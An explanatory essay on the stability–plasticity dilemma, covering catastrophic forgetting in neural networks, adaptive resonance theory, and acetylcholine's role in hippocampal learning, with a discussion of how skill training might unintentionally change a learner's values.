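# The Stability–Plasticity Dilemma: How Learners Can Keep Their Values While Acquiring Skills

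## What the stability–plasticity dilemma is

The stability–plasticity dilemma is the problem of how a learner can keep what it has already learned (stability) while continuing to learn from new experience (plasticity). A learner needs both, but they conflict because each synapse in a brain, like each adjustable number in an artificial neural network, serves many memories. A change that stores something new may damage something old, but a learner that blocks such changes may stop learning.

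Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly with facts and skills in mind. It is also relevant to values, meaning settled dispositions that guide choices across many tasks, such as honesty or care for others. When a person trains for a trade, or a company trains a language model to write software, learning the skill could also change values that nobody meant to change.

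### How a network learns

An artificial neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input, such as the pixels of a picture or a sentence encoded as numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each connection between units multiplies the signal it carries by a weight, an adjustable number comparable to the strength of a synapse. Everything the network has learned is in its weights.

To train the network, someone supplies examples with known answers and measures the error, often as the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. A method called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In a network with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation finds these directions by working backward from the output.

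Large language models learn in stages. They first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods usually adjust weights that already encode what the model learned earlier.

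Engineers cannot simply stop sharing weights, since much of a network's usefulness depends on it. Because the same weights handle similar examples, what the network learns from one carries over to the others. French's (1999) review of the first decade of research, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces forgetting to these shared weights. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) points out that giving every task its own weights would prevent interference, the damage that learning one thing does to another. But then nothing learned on one task could help with the next.

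### A learner with two weights

A small numerical example is enough to show interference. Suppose a learner has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at zero.

Task A maps the input (1, 1) to 1. The learner's first output is 0, which is too low by 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input, and since both inputs are 1, both weights rise equally. With a step size of 0.1, they rise to (0.1, 0.1), which makes the output 0.2. Every later step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5).

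Task B maps (1, 0) to 0. The learner at first outputs 0.5, which is too high, so w1 falls until it reaches 0. The second input is zero, so w2 has no effect on the error and stays at 0.5. Training ends at (0, 0.5), where the learner gets B right but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, giving the correct outputs of 1 on task A and 0 on task B, so limited capacity did not cause the forgetting. Training on B alone does not lead to these weights because the error on B does not depend on w2.

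On a graph with w1 and w2 as axes, the solutions to A form the line w1 + w2 = 1 and the solutions to B form the line w1 = 0. Training moves the weights to the nearest point on the current task's line. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes the same process for linear models with many weights, where training on each task projects the old solution onto the set of solutions to the new one. If some setting solves all the tasks, each projection brings the weights closer to a joint solution. In the example, the distance to (0, 1) shrinks from 1 to 0.71 to 0.5, even while the answer on A gets worse. If the learner kept alternating between the tasks, its answer on A would be 0.75 after its next turn at B, then 0.875, and so on toward 1. Theorists still use this set-up. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*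 (2026) derives limits on forgetting for learners that project onto one randomly drawn task after another.

The damage B does depends on how much its input overlaps with A's. Suppose B had instead mapped (1, −1) to 1. Training would then have moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), and the answer on A would have stayed at 1 because one weight rose by as much as the other fell. Real networks are less orderly. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts earlier learning.

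### Two ways to fail

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn over long training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as opposing failures to balance stability and plasticity.

The two-weight learner can show only forgetting, because an error on a new task always changes its weights, however long it has trained. We can make it rigid by freezing its weights at (0.5, 0.5), so that it still performs task A perfectly but always outputs 0.5 on task B. Deep networks can become rigid even when no one freezes their weights. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a model that has trained for a long time can still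 improve on new data within a fixed training budget.

*The stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that researchers have mostly studied excessive plasticity and excessive stability in separate fields. This is unfortunate because a method that reduces forgetting may do so by making the learner rigid. Learning need not use up a learner's plasticity, however. The learner may learn new tasks faster as it picks up structure they share with old ones, but *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) says researchers often neglect to measure this.

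### From Grossberg to continual learning

Stephen Grossberg, a theorist of brain function at Boston University, named the dilemma in a 1980 paper, according to Grossberg's *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013). Grossberg wanted to know how people can learn a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of their families. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In one example, the mapping from eye to hand used in reaching seems fixed in adults, yet they adapt rapidly when experimenters put inverting prisms over their eyes. The memory elements involved can therefore change fast, so something must keep them from changing in response to every passing signal. No single cell can determine which signals matter,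 because the success or failure of behavior is apparent only at the level of the whole system.

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, wanted a learning system to be plastic toward significant new events and stable toward irrelevant or often repeated ones. In their design, an input can change a stored category only if it matches that category well enough. Grossberg thought some forgetting is useful. Motor settings that suit an infant's body would hinder an adult, so a person should forget them while growing up.

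The problem became clearer in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained an artificial network on arithmetic in roughly the order a child might learn it. The network had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. It coded each digit by switching on three neighboring units, so digits close in value shared some of them. The network first learned to correctly answer all 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one. It was then trained on the 17 that include a two. By French's account, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

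The same network could learn all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them from the start. As with the weights (0, 1) above, some setting of the weights worked for both sets, but training on one set after the other missed it. People also forget when they learn things in sequence, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had subjects learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot abruptly.

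Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, gave networks standard recognition tests, in which a learner studies items one after another and must later tell them from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. They also failed in a way that McCloskey and Cohen's sums could not reveal. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones declined or fluctuated, whereas people generally improve with study. Ratcliff tried several variations on the models, and the difficulty was evidently not confined to arithmetic.

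To test how much these networks had really lost, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the arithmetic network with 16 sums in each set so that the sets did not overlap. The collapse recurred. The average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after a single pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones together with a new set, the threes. Correct answers on the ones rose from 12.5 percent to 86.3 percent in three passes and to 97.5 percent in five. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were no harder, so its weights must have kept something of the ones.

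The two-weight learner shows a small version of this effect, which psychologists call savings. When it returns to task A with weights (0, 0.5), it starts with half the error it had at zero, which saves about three training steps. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that much of catastrophic interference came from an artificially strict schedule in which old problems never came up again. They were probably right about children's arithmetic. But French reports that later work found cases of more severe forgetting, and quick relearning helps only if the learner is trained on the old task again.

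This work grew into the field of continual learning, which studies how to learn from a sequence of tasks or changing data without starting over. Usually, a model trains on one task after another and no longer has access to the earlier data. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) sorts the methods into five families: those that limit changes to the weights, replay old data or imitations of it, alter the steps of gradient descent, seek more robust internal representations, or give tasks their own parameters. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists learning in sequence without forgetting as one of the field's major unresolved challenges.

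Meinert and colleagues note that a system can easily appear to solve the dilemma if it stops updating, rehearses its entire past, or keeps a separate model for every task. The first approach gives up learning, and the other two require ever more storage or computation. In practice, engineers commonly train a model and then release it with its weights fixed.

### How researchers score forgetting

The plainest test is to go back to an old task after training on later ones. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* defines forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy the model ever reached on a task to its accuracy at the end. A related score, backward transfer, starts from the accuracy just after the model learned the task. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, give the formula for a sequence of T tasks:

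BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (a(T,i) − a(i,i)), summed over i from 1 to T − 1

Here a(i,i) is the score on task i immediately after training on it, and a(T,i) is the score on task i after training on the last task, T. Negative backward transfer means forgetting, and positive backward transfer means that later training improved performance on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned two tasks, and its accuracy on the first fell from 100 percent to zero, so its backward transfer is −100 percentage points. Accuracy isn't defined for the two-weight learner, but we can score it by the negative of its squared error. Its score on task A falls from 0 to −0.25, so its backward transfer is −0.25.

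A bad score does not show where in the network the loss occurred. Kim and colleagues trained language models on sequences of classification tasks, then examined the output layer, which produces the final answer, separately from the rest of the network. The models' answers often suggested severe forgetting, but a new classifier trained on the frozen network's internal signals recovered most of the old performance. In another test, they retrained only the existing output layer. This closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together after plain sequential fine-tuning, and 96 to 99 percent of it for methods that replay old data or keep a model near its earlier outputs.

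This repeats the savings result in a modern setting, and the same caution applies. A newly trained classifier can compensate for internal signals that have shifted or weakened, so it may overstate how much the network has retained. Until the model is repaired, its users still get its own answers rather than the new classifier's, so the retained information matters mainly to people who want to repair it.

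### Why values are a special case

All these scores depend on someone still having a test for the old task and running it. This condition often isn't met for values. A programming course ends with a programming exam, which rarely includes a situation where lying would help. Honesty matters most in such situations, but they are a small part of ordinary work, so average performance could stay high while the learner became less honest. There may also be no single set of old examples to retest on, since a value affects behavior across many different tasks.

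Some changes in values are cases of forgetting, but not all. Suppose a trainee salesman used to tell customers about a product's faults, and after a year no longer does. If he spent the year practicing pitches, nobody ever mentioned candor, and the habit faded as other habits grew, then the training overwrote the value. Task B damaged task A in the same way, even though the new lesson contained nothing about the old answer. This is value drift in the strict sense, an unintended change in values as a side effect of other learning.

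Perhaps instead the manager paid a bonus for keeping quiet about faults. The training then retaught the value, because its content opposed the old disposition. In the two-weight learner, this would be a new task that maps (1, 1) to 0. No weights can satisfy both this task and task A, so neither extra capacity nor a better path through the weights would help. The learner can keep its old answer only by not learning the new task.

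Or the trainee may have reconsidered the value, found that customers were hearing about minor faults that did not concern them, and decided to mention only the faults that could affect their choice. The two-weight learner cannot revise a value for reasons like this, because it cannot weigh one answer against another. In such a case, protecting the old value could preserve a mistake. Even for ordinary skills, Meinert and colleagues want a lifelong learner to remain able to revise what it has retained.

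The trainee's silence looks the same from the outside in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the training rewarded and whether the trainee has reasons for the change that they would have taken seriously before it happened. Even that evidence can mislead, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already do.

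## Adaptive resonance theory: learning only when input matches a category

Grossberg believes that brains already solve the dilemma. Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which he introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter, describes a learner that sorts inputs into categories. For each category, it stores a template, a record of the features its members share. The learner changes a template only when an input matches it closely enough. Otherwise it tries another category, and if none fits, it creates a new one.

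### The case against learning from errors

Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that networks trained by backpropagation forget because the current error determines how their shared weights change, even if those weights store something still useful. A step large enough to remove the error at once could overwrite much of what the network had learned, so engineers take small steps and repeat the examples many times. Even then, Grossberg argues, an unpredictable part of the memory can collapse. Grossberg also doubts that brains could learn this way, because the error signal has to reach weights throughout the network and the model has no pathways to carry it there.

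Researchers have proposed many repairs, such as slowing change in the weights that matter most to old tasks. Grossberg compares these repairs to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which improved the model's fit without correcting its basic mistake.

The critique has some recent support. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that when a deep network learns a new task, its weights tend to move in the directions to which the old tasks are most sensitive, the steep sides of French's weight cliffs. But it also describes modified forms of gradient descent that reduce this tendency, at least in simplified networks, so the problem may be fixable without giving up learning from errors.

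### How ART 1 works

The simplest version, ART 1, dates from 1987. Its inputs and templates are binary, with each feature either present (1) or absent (0). Below, I is the input, w is a category's template, I AND w keeps only the features present in both, and bars around a pattern give its number of ones. The steps follow Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco's *A Modified ART 1 Algorithm more suitable for VLSI Implementations*.

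When an input arrives, every category receives a score:

T = L × |I AND w| / (L − 1 + |w|)

L is a constant greater than 1. The score rises with the number of shared features and falls with the size of the template, so if two templates share equally many features with the input, the smaller one scores higher. Only the category with the highest score becomes active, so this is an extreme case of a sparse code, which uses few cells at a time.

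The network then compares the input with the winner's template and applies a test:

|I AND w| / |I| ≥ ρ

The left side is the share of the input's features that the template also contains. The threshold ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the vigilance. If the input passes, the template loses every feature that the input lacks:

new w = I AND old w

This rule, called fast learning, makes the whole change in one presentation and leaves all other templates unchanged. If the input fails the test, a reset signal switches off the winning category for as long as the input lasts, and the network tests the category with the next highest score. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the network opens a new category with the input as its template once every existing category has failed.

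Carpenter and Grossberg assign the matching to an "attentional" subsystem and the reset to an "orienting" subsystem. They argue that the attentional subsystem alone would face the original dilemma, because it would either be unable to form new categories or keep recoding the old ones.

Suppose a category has the template 11011 and the input 11100 arrives. The template shares two of the input's three features, so the match is 2/3. If the vigilance is 0.8, that match is too low for the input to join the category. With no other category to try, the network creates a new one for 11100 and leaves the old template unchanged.

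At a vigilance of 0.6, the same input passes and the template shrinks to 11000. If the network then receives its original pattern, 11011, again, only two of the pattern's four features match the template. That match of 0.5 is below the vigilance level, so the network has to open another category to relearn the pattern that created the first one.

The outcome also depends on how the design handles unused categories. In Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco's version, they start with templates of all ones and compete from the beginning. In this example, an unused category would immediately outscore 11011, so the old template would remain unchanged at either vigilance.

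### What the stability theorems prove

Learning can only change a template's ones to zeros. With M features, a template can therefore change at most M − 1 times, or four times in the example. Carpenter and Grossberg proved in 1987 that for any list of binary inputs, in any order, every template eventually stops changing. Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco restate the results for fast learning, where a network with finitely many categories finishes learning after a finite number of presentations. From then on, the network either assigns each input directly to the category with the largest template wholly contained in it, or leaves the input uncategorized because no category is free.

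The templates soon stop changing. Once 11011 has opened its second category, they are 11000 and 11011, and each input goes to its own category. If the network had had room for only one category, it would have permanently lost 11011.

The theorems guarantee that templates settle, but not that an input keeps its category in the meantime or that the final categories are useful. The network can also run out of room, after which it can't learn anything that doesn't fit an existing category. Grossberg answers that the capacity can be as large as the designer likes. This is true of a computer model, but it replaces the problem of protecting weights with the problem of supplying enough storage.

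Carpenter and Grossberg also tested ART 1 without the comparison between input and template. They repeatedly showed the network four patterns in the order A, B, C, A, D. Grossberg recounts that on every pass, the network put A in one category the first time and in a different one the second time. With the comparison restored, the categories became stable. The result supports the match rule, but it weakens the claim that learning from errors is the cause of forgetting, because the network without the comparison used no error signal and still kept overwriting what it had learned about A.

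### What fuzzy ART and ARTMAP add

ART 1 does not detect missing features. Suppose the template is 11011 and a smudge turns an input of 11011 into 11010. All three remaining features are in the template, so the match is 1 and the smudged pattern passes at any vigilance. The template then shrinks to 11010. The clean pattern now matches it at only 3/4 and fails at a vigilance of 0.8.

Fuzzy ART accepts features with any value from 0 to 1 and replaces AND with the smaller of the two numbers, feature by feature. Its designers added complement coding, which stores 1 − x alongside each feature x, so that a feature's absence counts as much as its presence. The coded values for an input with d features therefore always sum to d. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the network less sensitive to the overall size of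 its inputs and limits the growth of categories.

Complement coding also prevents the loss in the worked example. The coded forms of 11011 and 11100 share two of five ones, so their match is only 0.4, and the second pattern can't alter the first one's template even at a vigilance of 0.6. More generally, under fast learning, no component of a template exceeds the same component of any input it has absorbed, and the template's components always sum to at least ρd, so each of those inputs still matches the template at ρ or better. An input may still move to another category if that category comes to score higher.

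ARTMAP, which Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds introduced in 1991, extends adaptive resonance theory to training with correct answers. It links categories of inputs to categories of answers, such as pictures of objects to their names. When the winning category predicts the wrong answer, the network raises its vigilance just enough for the current match to fail, then searches for another category. This procedure, called match tracking, makes categories only as narrow as needed to correct the error.

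ARTMAP can solve the two tasks that the two-weight learner failed on. With complement coding, task A's input (1, 1) becomes 1100, and the network stores it with the answer 1. Task B's input (1, 0) becomes 1001, which matches A's template at 0.5. At low vigilance, the network first answers 1. When it receives the correct answer, 0, it raises vigilance above 0.5 and creates a new category for B. The network has to store this second category, but A's template is unchanged, so it still answers 1 on A, whereas gradient descent had reduced that answer to 0.5.

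A task that maps (1, 1) to 0 is still impossible. The input already matches its template perfectly, so no narrower category could separate the old mapping from the new one.

### Testing the claim

Grossberg lists 17 computational problems of backpropagation and says that ART overcomes all of them. But Carpenter (1996), in *Distributed Activation, Search, and Learning by ART and ARTMAP Neural Networks*, acknowledges that giving each input a single winning category keeps memories stable but can make categories multiply under fast learning, which takes more storage. Cairns and colleagues found that training fuzzy ARTMAP to resist deliberately distorted images often roughly doubled the number of categories.

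The growth can be manageable when the inputs are already well organized. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) places a related classifier, which also adds prototypes as needed, on top of a large pretrained image network. The classifier needed about 18 to 21 prototypes per class on three image benchmarks. It matched or outperformed methods that keep old images for retraining, while using similar or less storage. But backpropagation had trained the underlying network, so the result supports combining the two approaches and is little evidence about whether one could replace the other.

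The number of categories also depends on the vigilance, which someone has to choose. When Carpenter and Grossberg showed ART 1 the first 20 letters of the alphabet, it formed four categories at a vigilance of 0.5 and nine at 0.8. At the lower setting, A, B, C and D shared a category. ARTMAP can raise vigilance when it makes a mistake, and in the brain a chemical signal such as acetylcholine may do the same. But a network without feedback can't detect that its categories are too broad.

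The order in which a network sees the same inputs also affects how it classifies later ones. If the two patterns from the ART 1 example are presented with 11100 first, again at a vigilance of 0.6, 11011 matches the template 11100 at only 2/4 and opens its own category. The network ends up with the templates 11100 and 11011, whereas the original order produced 11000 and 11011. If L is 2, the new input 11001 now joins the category of 11011, but after the original order it would join the category of 11100. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) cites several attempts to reduce this effect, including networks with two levels of vigilance.

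A good match also doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Cairns and colleagues used full knowledge of the network's categories to design small changes to images of digits, letters and clothing. The changes made ordinary fuzzy ARTMAP misclassify the images between 89 and 100 percent of the time. Ordinary deep networks are also vulnerable to such attacks. But the researchers also proved that after training on its own failures, fuzzy ARTMAP can match an input it gets wrong more closely than one it gets right. The match score could therefore mislead an engineer who used it to decide when to trust the network.

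ART has been used in practice. Grossberg mentions a system for retrieving part designs that Boeing used on the 777, along with many applications in medicine and industry. Another learner of this kind, Cobweb/4V, also resists forgetting. It builds a hierarchy of concepts and doesn't retrain on old examples. *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) reports strong results for it on sequences of visual tasks. Still, engineers build today's leading language models with backpropagation. The success of these models doesn't refute Grossberg's complaint about forgetting, since engineers usually release them with fixed weights. It does show that learning from errors can produce far richer internal representations than ART has yet produced by itself.

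### Evidence from the brain

Grossberg points to recordings from the visual, inferotemporal and prefrontal cortex in which expectations affect the response to incoming signals, as ART's templates would. The hippocampus is the main candidate for the orienting subsystem, since it is needed for forming new memories and responds to novelty and to mismatches. Grossberg also cites synchronized activity between brain areas as a sign of "resonance", the state in which an input and a matching expectation strengthen each other. In ART, rapid new learning happens only in this state.

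Grossberg says later data have supported all of the theory's foundational hypotheses, but the reviews he cites are his own. Neuroscientists widely accept that expectations shape perception and that the hippocampus responds to novelty, but neither finding requires ART's cycle of reset and search, and rival theories of memory also explain them. Grossberg's claim that all conscious states are resonant states is even less widely accepted. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* calls ART a partial solution because it adds new "neurons" and doesn't allow forgetting, although people do forget.

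### A match rule for values

The letters E and F look so alike that an unsupervised ART network could put them in one category. Grossberg uses this example to show that some distinctions are cultural and that a learner needs outside feedback to make them. Many moral distinctions are also cultural and require such feedback.

Suppose a trainee doctor has learned to discuss test results with a patient's family when the patient has agreed. The template for such cases has ten features, one of which is the patient's agreement. A new case has the other nine, but not the patient's agreement. In ART 1 the match is 9/9, so the case passes at any vigilance and the trainee shares the results. Worse, the learning rule then deletes agreement from the template. Complement coding lowers the match to 9/10, but the case still passes at a vigilance of 0.8, and from then on the category ignores whether the patient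 agreed.

A vigilance of 0.95 would keep this case out, but it would also keep out a case that differed only in the day of the week, because the rule counts all features equally. Earlier stages of processing could select and weight the features before matching, as Grossberg assumes they do for vision, so that agreement counts for much more than the day of the week. But those stages would then already contain the moral knowledge, and something would have to keep them stable too.

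Feedback could separate the two cases, just as it separates E from F. In Carpenter and Grossberg's model, negative reinforcement raises vigilance after a mistake. This works if somebody notices the breach and objects. If the trainee's supervisor only checks whether families are satisfied, the trainee gets no such signal, and the template stays as it was after the last case.

High vigilance also has a drawback, since values are supposed to apply in unfamiliar situations. A trainee who had learned to be honest with patients might treat an insurance form as a new kind of case and have no disposition to fill it in honestly, even though what they learned with patients was fully preserved.

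Grossberg's wider theory suggests one way to keep skills separate from values. He restricts ART to perception and thought, and assigns movement to a separate system that learns from errors and can overwrite old settings. Learning to suture might then leave a surgeon's values unchanged. But much of what a surgeon learns is when to operate and what to tell the patient, and in Grossberg's scheme those lessons would go into the same system of categories as the values.

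## Chemical signals that switch the brain between learning and protecting

The match rule in adaptive resonance theory protects one category at a time. Brains may also have a broader safeguard that makes a whole region more or less ready to learn. Some neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators over wide areas. These chemicals affect how strongly other neurons drive one another and how easily their synapses change. Since the 1990s, the neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo has argued that the neuromodulator acetylcholine shifts the hippocampus between taking in new information and retrieving old memories.

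### Why recall can spoil learning

Neurons in CA3, part of the hippocampus, connect heavily with one another. These recurrent connections let a fragment of a memory bring back the rest. For example, an animal that buried food in summer can find the spot in winter, even though the flowers around it have gone. In *A specific role for septohippocampal acetylcholine in memory?*, Easton, Douchamps and colleagues (2012) use an example of Hasselmo's to explain how the same connections can interfere with new learning.

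A person learns the word pair "Leather–Holster" and then, in a second list, "Leather–Boot". Suppose a link between two cells gains one unit of strength whenever they fire together. The first list links Holster to Leather and to the cells that represent that list, each with a strength of 1. During the second list, "Leather" reactivates Holster, which fires along with Boot and the cells for the new list. Holster's link to Leather rises to 2, and it gains a link of 1 to the new list. When the person later tries to recall Leather's partner from the second list, Holster receives 2 + 1 = 3 units of input and Boot only 1 + 1 = 2, so the person recalls Holster instead. The old memory has also gained a link between Holster and Boot, although the two words never appeared together.

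If something weakens the recurrent connections while the person studies the second list, Holster stays inactive and gains no new links. Boot then wins by 2 to 1 when the person recalls the second list, and Holster wins by the same margin when they recall the first.

Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old learning harms new learning. Catastrophic forgetting is the reverse. Hasselmo's switch keeps old memories from picking up false links, but it does not stop new learning from overwriting a synapse that an old memory depends on.

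### How acetylcholine could act as a switch

The hippocampal area CA1 receives signals about the current surroundings from the entorhinal cortex and recalled associations from CA3. Easton and colleagues explain that acetylcholine strongly suppresses the synapses among CA3 cells and from CA3 to CA1, but only mildly affects those from the entorhinal cortex. According to *Modulation of Hippocampal Circuits by Muscarinic and Nicotinic Receptors*, acetylcholine strengthens incoming signals through nicotinic receptors and weakens feedback through a muscarinic receptor called M4.

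Acetylcholine also makes synapses easier to strengthen. If a receiving cell fires 20 milliseconds before the sending cell, the synapse between them normally weakens, but at high acetylcholine levels it strengthens. When the level falls, recurrent connections regain their influence and plasticity drops. *Dual Coding with STDP in a Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model* simulates this switch with a single number, which is 1 during learning and lower during recall. The model divides the strength of the recurrent connections by this number, so they are stronger during recall.

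When the hippocampus detects something unexpected, it signals to cells in the medial septum, which release more acetylcholine into the hippocampus. The effect lasts from seconds to minutes. Hasselmo also proposed a faster alternation between encoding (storing new information) and retrieval within the theta rhythm, a wave of hippocampal activity that repeats 4 to 12 times a second in rats. Encoding would happen mainly in one part of each wave and retrieval in another.

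### Tests in animals and people

If Hasselmo is right, losing acetylcholine should do the most harm when one cue has several associations. Easton and colleagues cite two results that fit this prediction. Scopolamine, a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors, impaired people's learning of word pairs more when the two lists shared words. Rats that had lost acetylcholine cells struggled in a water maze when the goal moved from day to day. But *Impaired spatial learning and suppression of sharp wave ripples by cholinergic activation* notes that destroying only the acetylcholine cells of the medial septum has relatively little effect on learning and memory. The switch may therefore be unnecessary for many tasks.

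Evidence also suggests that low acetylcholine levels are useful after learning. In the same work, activating these cells when animals were at a goal impaired their learning and suppressed ripples, brief bursts of fast activity linked to consolidation. *Cholinergic modulation of cognition*, a review of drug studies in people, also reports that raising acetylcholine after encoding is counterproductive.

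Gedankien, Kriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Cholinergic blockade reveals a role for human hippocampal theta in memory encoding*, separated scopolamine's effects on encoding from its effects on retrieval in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. Each patient had one session with scopolamine and another with a placebo, and neither the patients nor the testers knew which drug was given. In each of a session's four blocks, patients studied 90 word pairs, did some arithmetic, and then judged whether each of 120 pairs was intact, rearranged or new. The injection came in the second block, after the patients had studied the pairs and about 15 minutes before the test, so the drug could affect only retrieval in that block. It was present throughout the third and fourth blocks.

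Memory was significantly worse in the last two blocks (p = 0.004) but not in the second (p = 0.15). Scopolamine impaired only the recognition of intact pairs, which requires recollection, and patients who received higher doses were more impaired (correlation −0.80). The drug disrupted the slow theta rhythm (2 to 4 cycles a second) during both encoding and retrieval, even in the second block, where memory was not significantly worse.

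The memory results support the view that people need acetylcholine to store memories but not to retrieve them. The theta results surprised Gedankien and colleagues, who had expected the drug not to affect theta during retrieval. They now suggest that theta during retrieval reflects the updating of a memory as it comes to mind. They also discuss the possibility that theta does help retrieval but other brain areas can compensate when it fails. Pizzarelli and Griguoli (2026) say in their commentary, *Rethinking how memories are retrieved*, that the findings challenge current understanding of these rhythms.

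The findings also raise doubts about the faster alternation. In the placebo session, theta was at nearly the same point in its cycle half a second after a study cue as after a test cue, differing by an average of about 9 degrees out of 360. Easton and colleagues found that in rats, CA1 cells fire later in the cycle in new places than in familiar ones, and that scopolamine abolishes this difference. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the rat study measured when individual cells fired relative to the theta rhythm, whereas the human study measured the rhythm's timing relative to the cue.

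Hasselmo's account also predicts that blocking acetylcholine improves retrieval, but Gedankien and colleagues saw no improvement. Only nine patients remained in the memory analysis after exclusions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The experiment also did not test whether acetylcholine protects one memory from another, because the word pairs did not repeat across blocks.

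Other experiments suggest that encoding and retrieval may not strictly exclude each other. Poskanzer, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding*, taught people which kinds of scene follow which, then had them predict the next kind while looking at new pictures. Across three experiments, the 197 participants remembered a picture better when they correctly predicted what kind would follow it. Sherman and Turk-Browne had earlier found that pictures which allowed a prediction were harder to remember. Sherman (2026), in *How Prediction of the Future Affects Encoding of the Present*, points out that participants saw each picture for one second in the earlier study, but for three or four in the newer one. The longer time may have let them finish recalling and return to encoding. If so, the brain does switch between retrieval and encoding,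 but quickly, and acetylcholine may be too slow to do all of the switching.

### Acetylcholine during sleep

Acetylcholine falls very low in non-REM sleep but rises especially high in REM sleep, when the brain takes in little from outside. A high level therefore doesn't always mean the hippocampus is recording new experience.

In *Cholinergic modulation of neural networks supports sequential and complementary roles*, Satchell, Butel-Fry and colleagues (2025) simulated a network with 40 cells that held a memory, 80 other excitatory cells and 20 inhibitory cells. At low acetylcholine, the inhibitory cells fired less, and the memory cells recruited others into the memory. At high acetylcholine, a state resembling REM sleep, stronger inhibition silenced all but the most strongly recruited cells. When the network held more than one memory, this pruning also reduced the overlap between them. The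 low-acetylcholine state had to come first, because a network that began in the REM-like state failed to recruit new cells.

Recordings from mice fit part of the model. More pairs of hippocampal cells became more coordinated during REM sleep after the mice learned to fear a place than before. But the experiment did not test whether acetylcholine caused the change. The model also differs from the simple switch because its memories grow when acetylcholine is low, whereas Hasselmo's account has less plasticity in that state.

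### Signals of uncertainty

Angela Yu and Peter Dayan gave acetylcholine a more general role. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* summarizes their theory, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of a cue. A related chemical, noradrenaline, signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the situation itself seems to have changed. A commuter faces expected uncertainty when the train is often late at rush hour, and unexpected uncertainty when the railway changes its timetable without notice.

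The theory uses Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / Z

Here p(h) is the learner's confidence in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence d, and p(d | h) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Z scales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a delay is three times as likely on an unreliable line as on a reliable one. After one delay, a commuter who was 90 percent sure that the line was reliable becomes 75 percent sure, while one who was 50 percent sure becomes 25 percent sure. An uncertain learner should therefore rely more on new evidence and learn more from it. In the theory, both chemicals push the brain to do this.

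Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, tested these ideas in 128 volunteers, who took either a placebo or a drug that blocked acetylcholine, noradrenaline or dopamine. The volunteers pressed a button for each of 1,200 images, and the rule for which image was likely to come next changed without warning every 50 trials. Blocking acetylcholine slowed their learning of each rule by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with placebo.

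The evidence on noradrenaline was weaker. Blocking it made volunteers more quickly revise their estimates of how changeable the task was, but this effect did not survive the main correction for multiple comparisons. Blocking acetylcholine had a stronger effect in the same direction. The experiment supports a role for acetylcholine in learning under uncertainty, but not the idea that the two chemicals have clearly separate roles.

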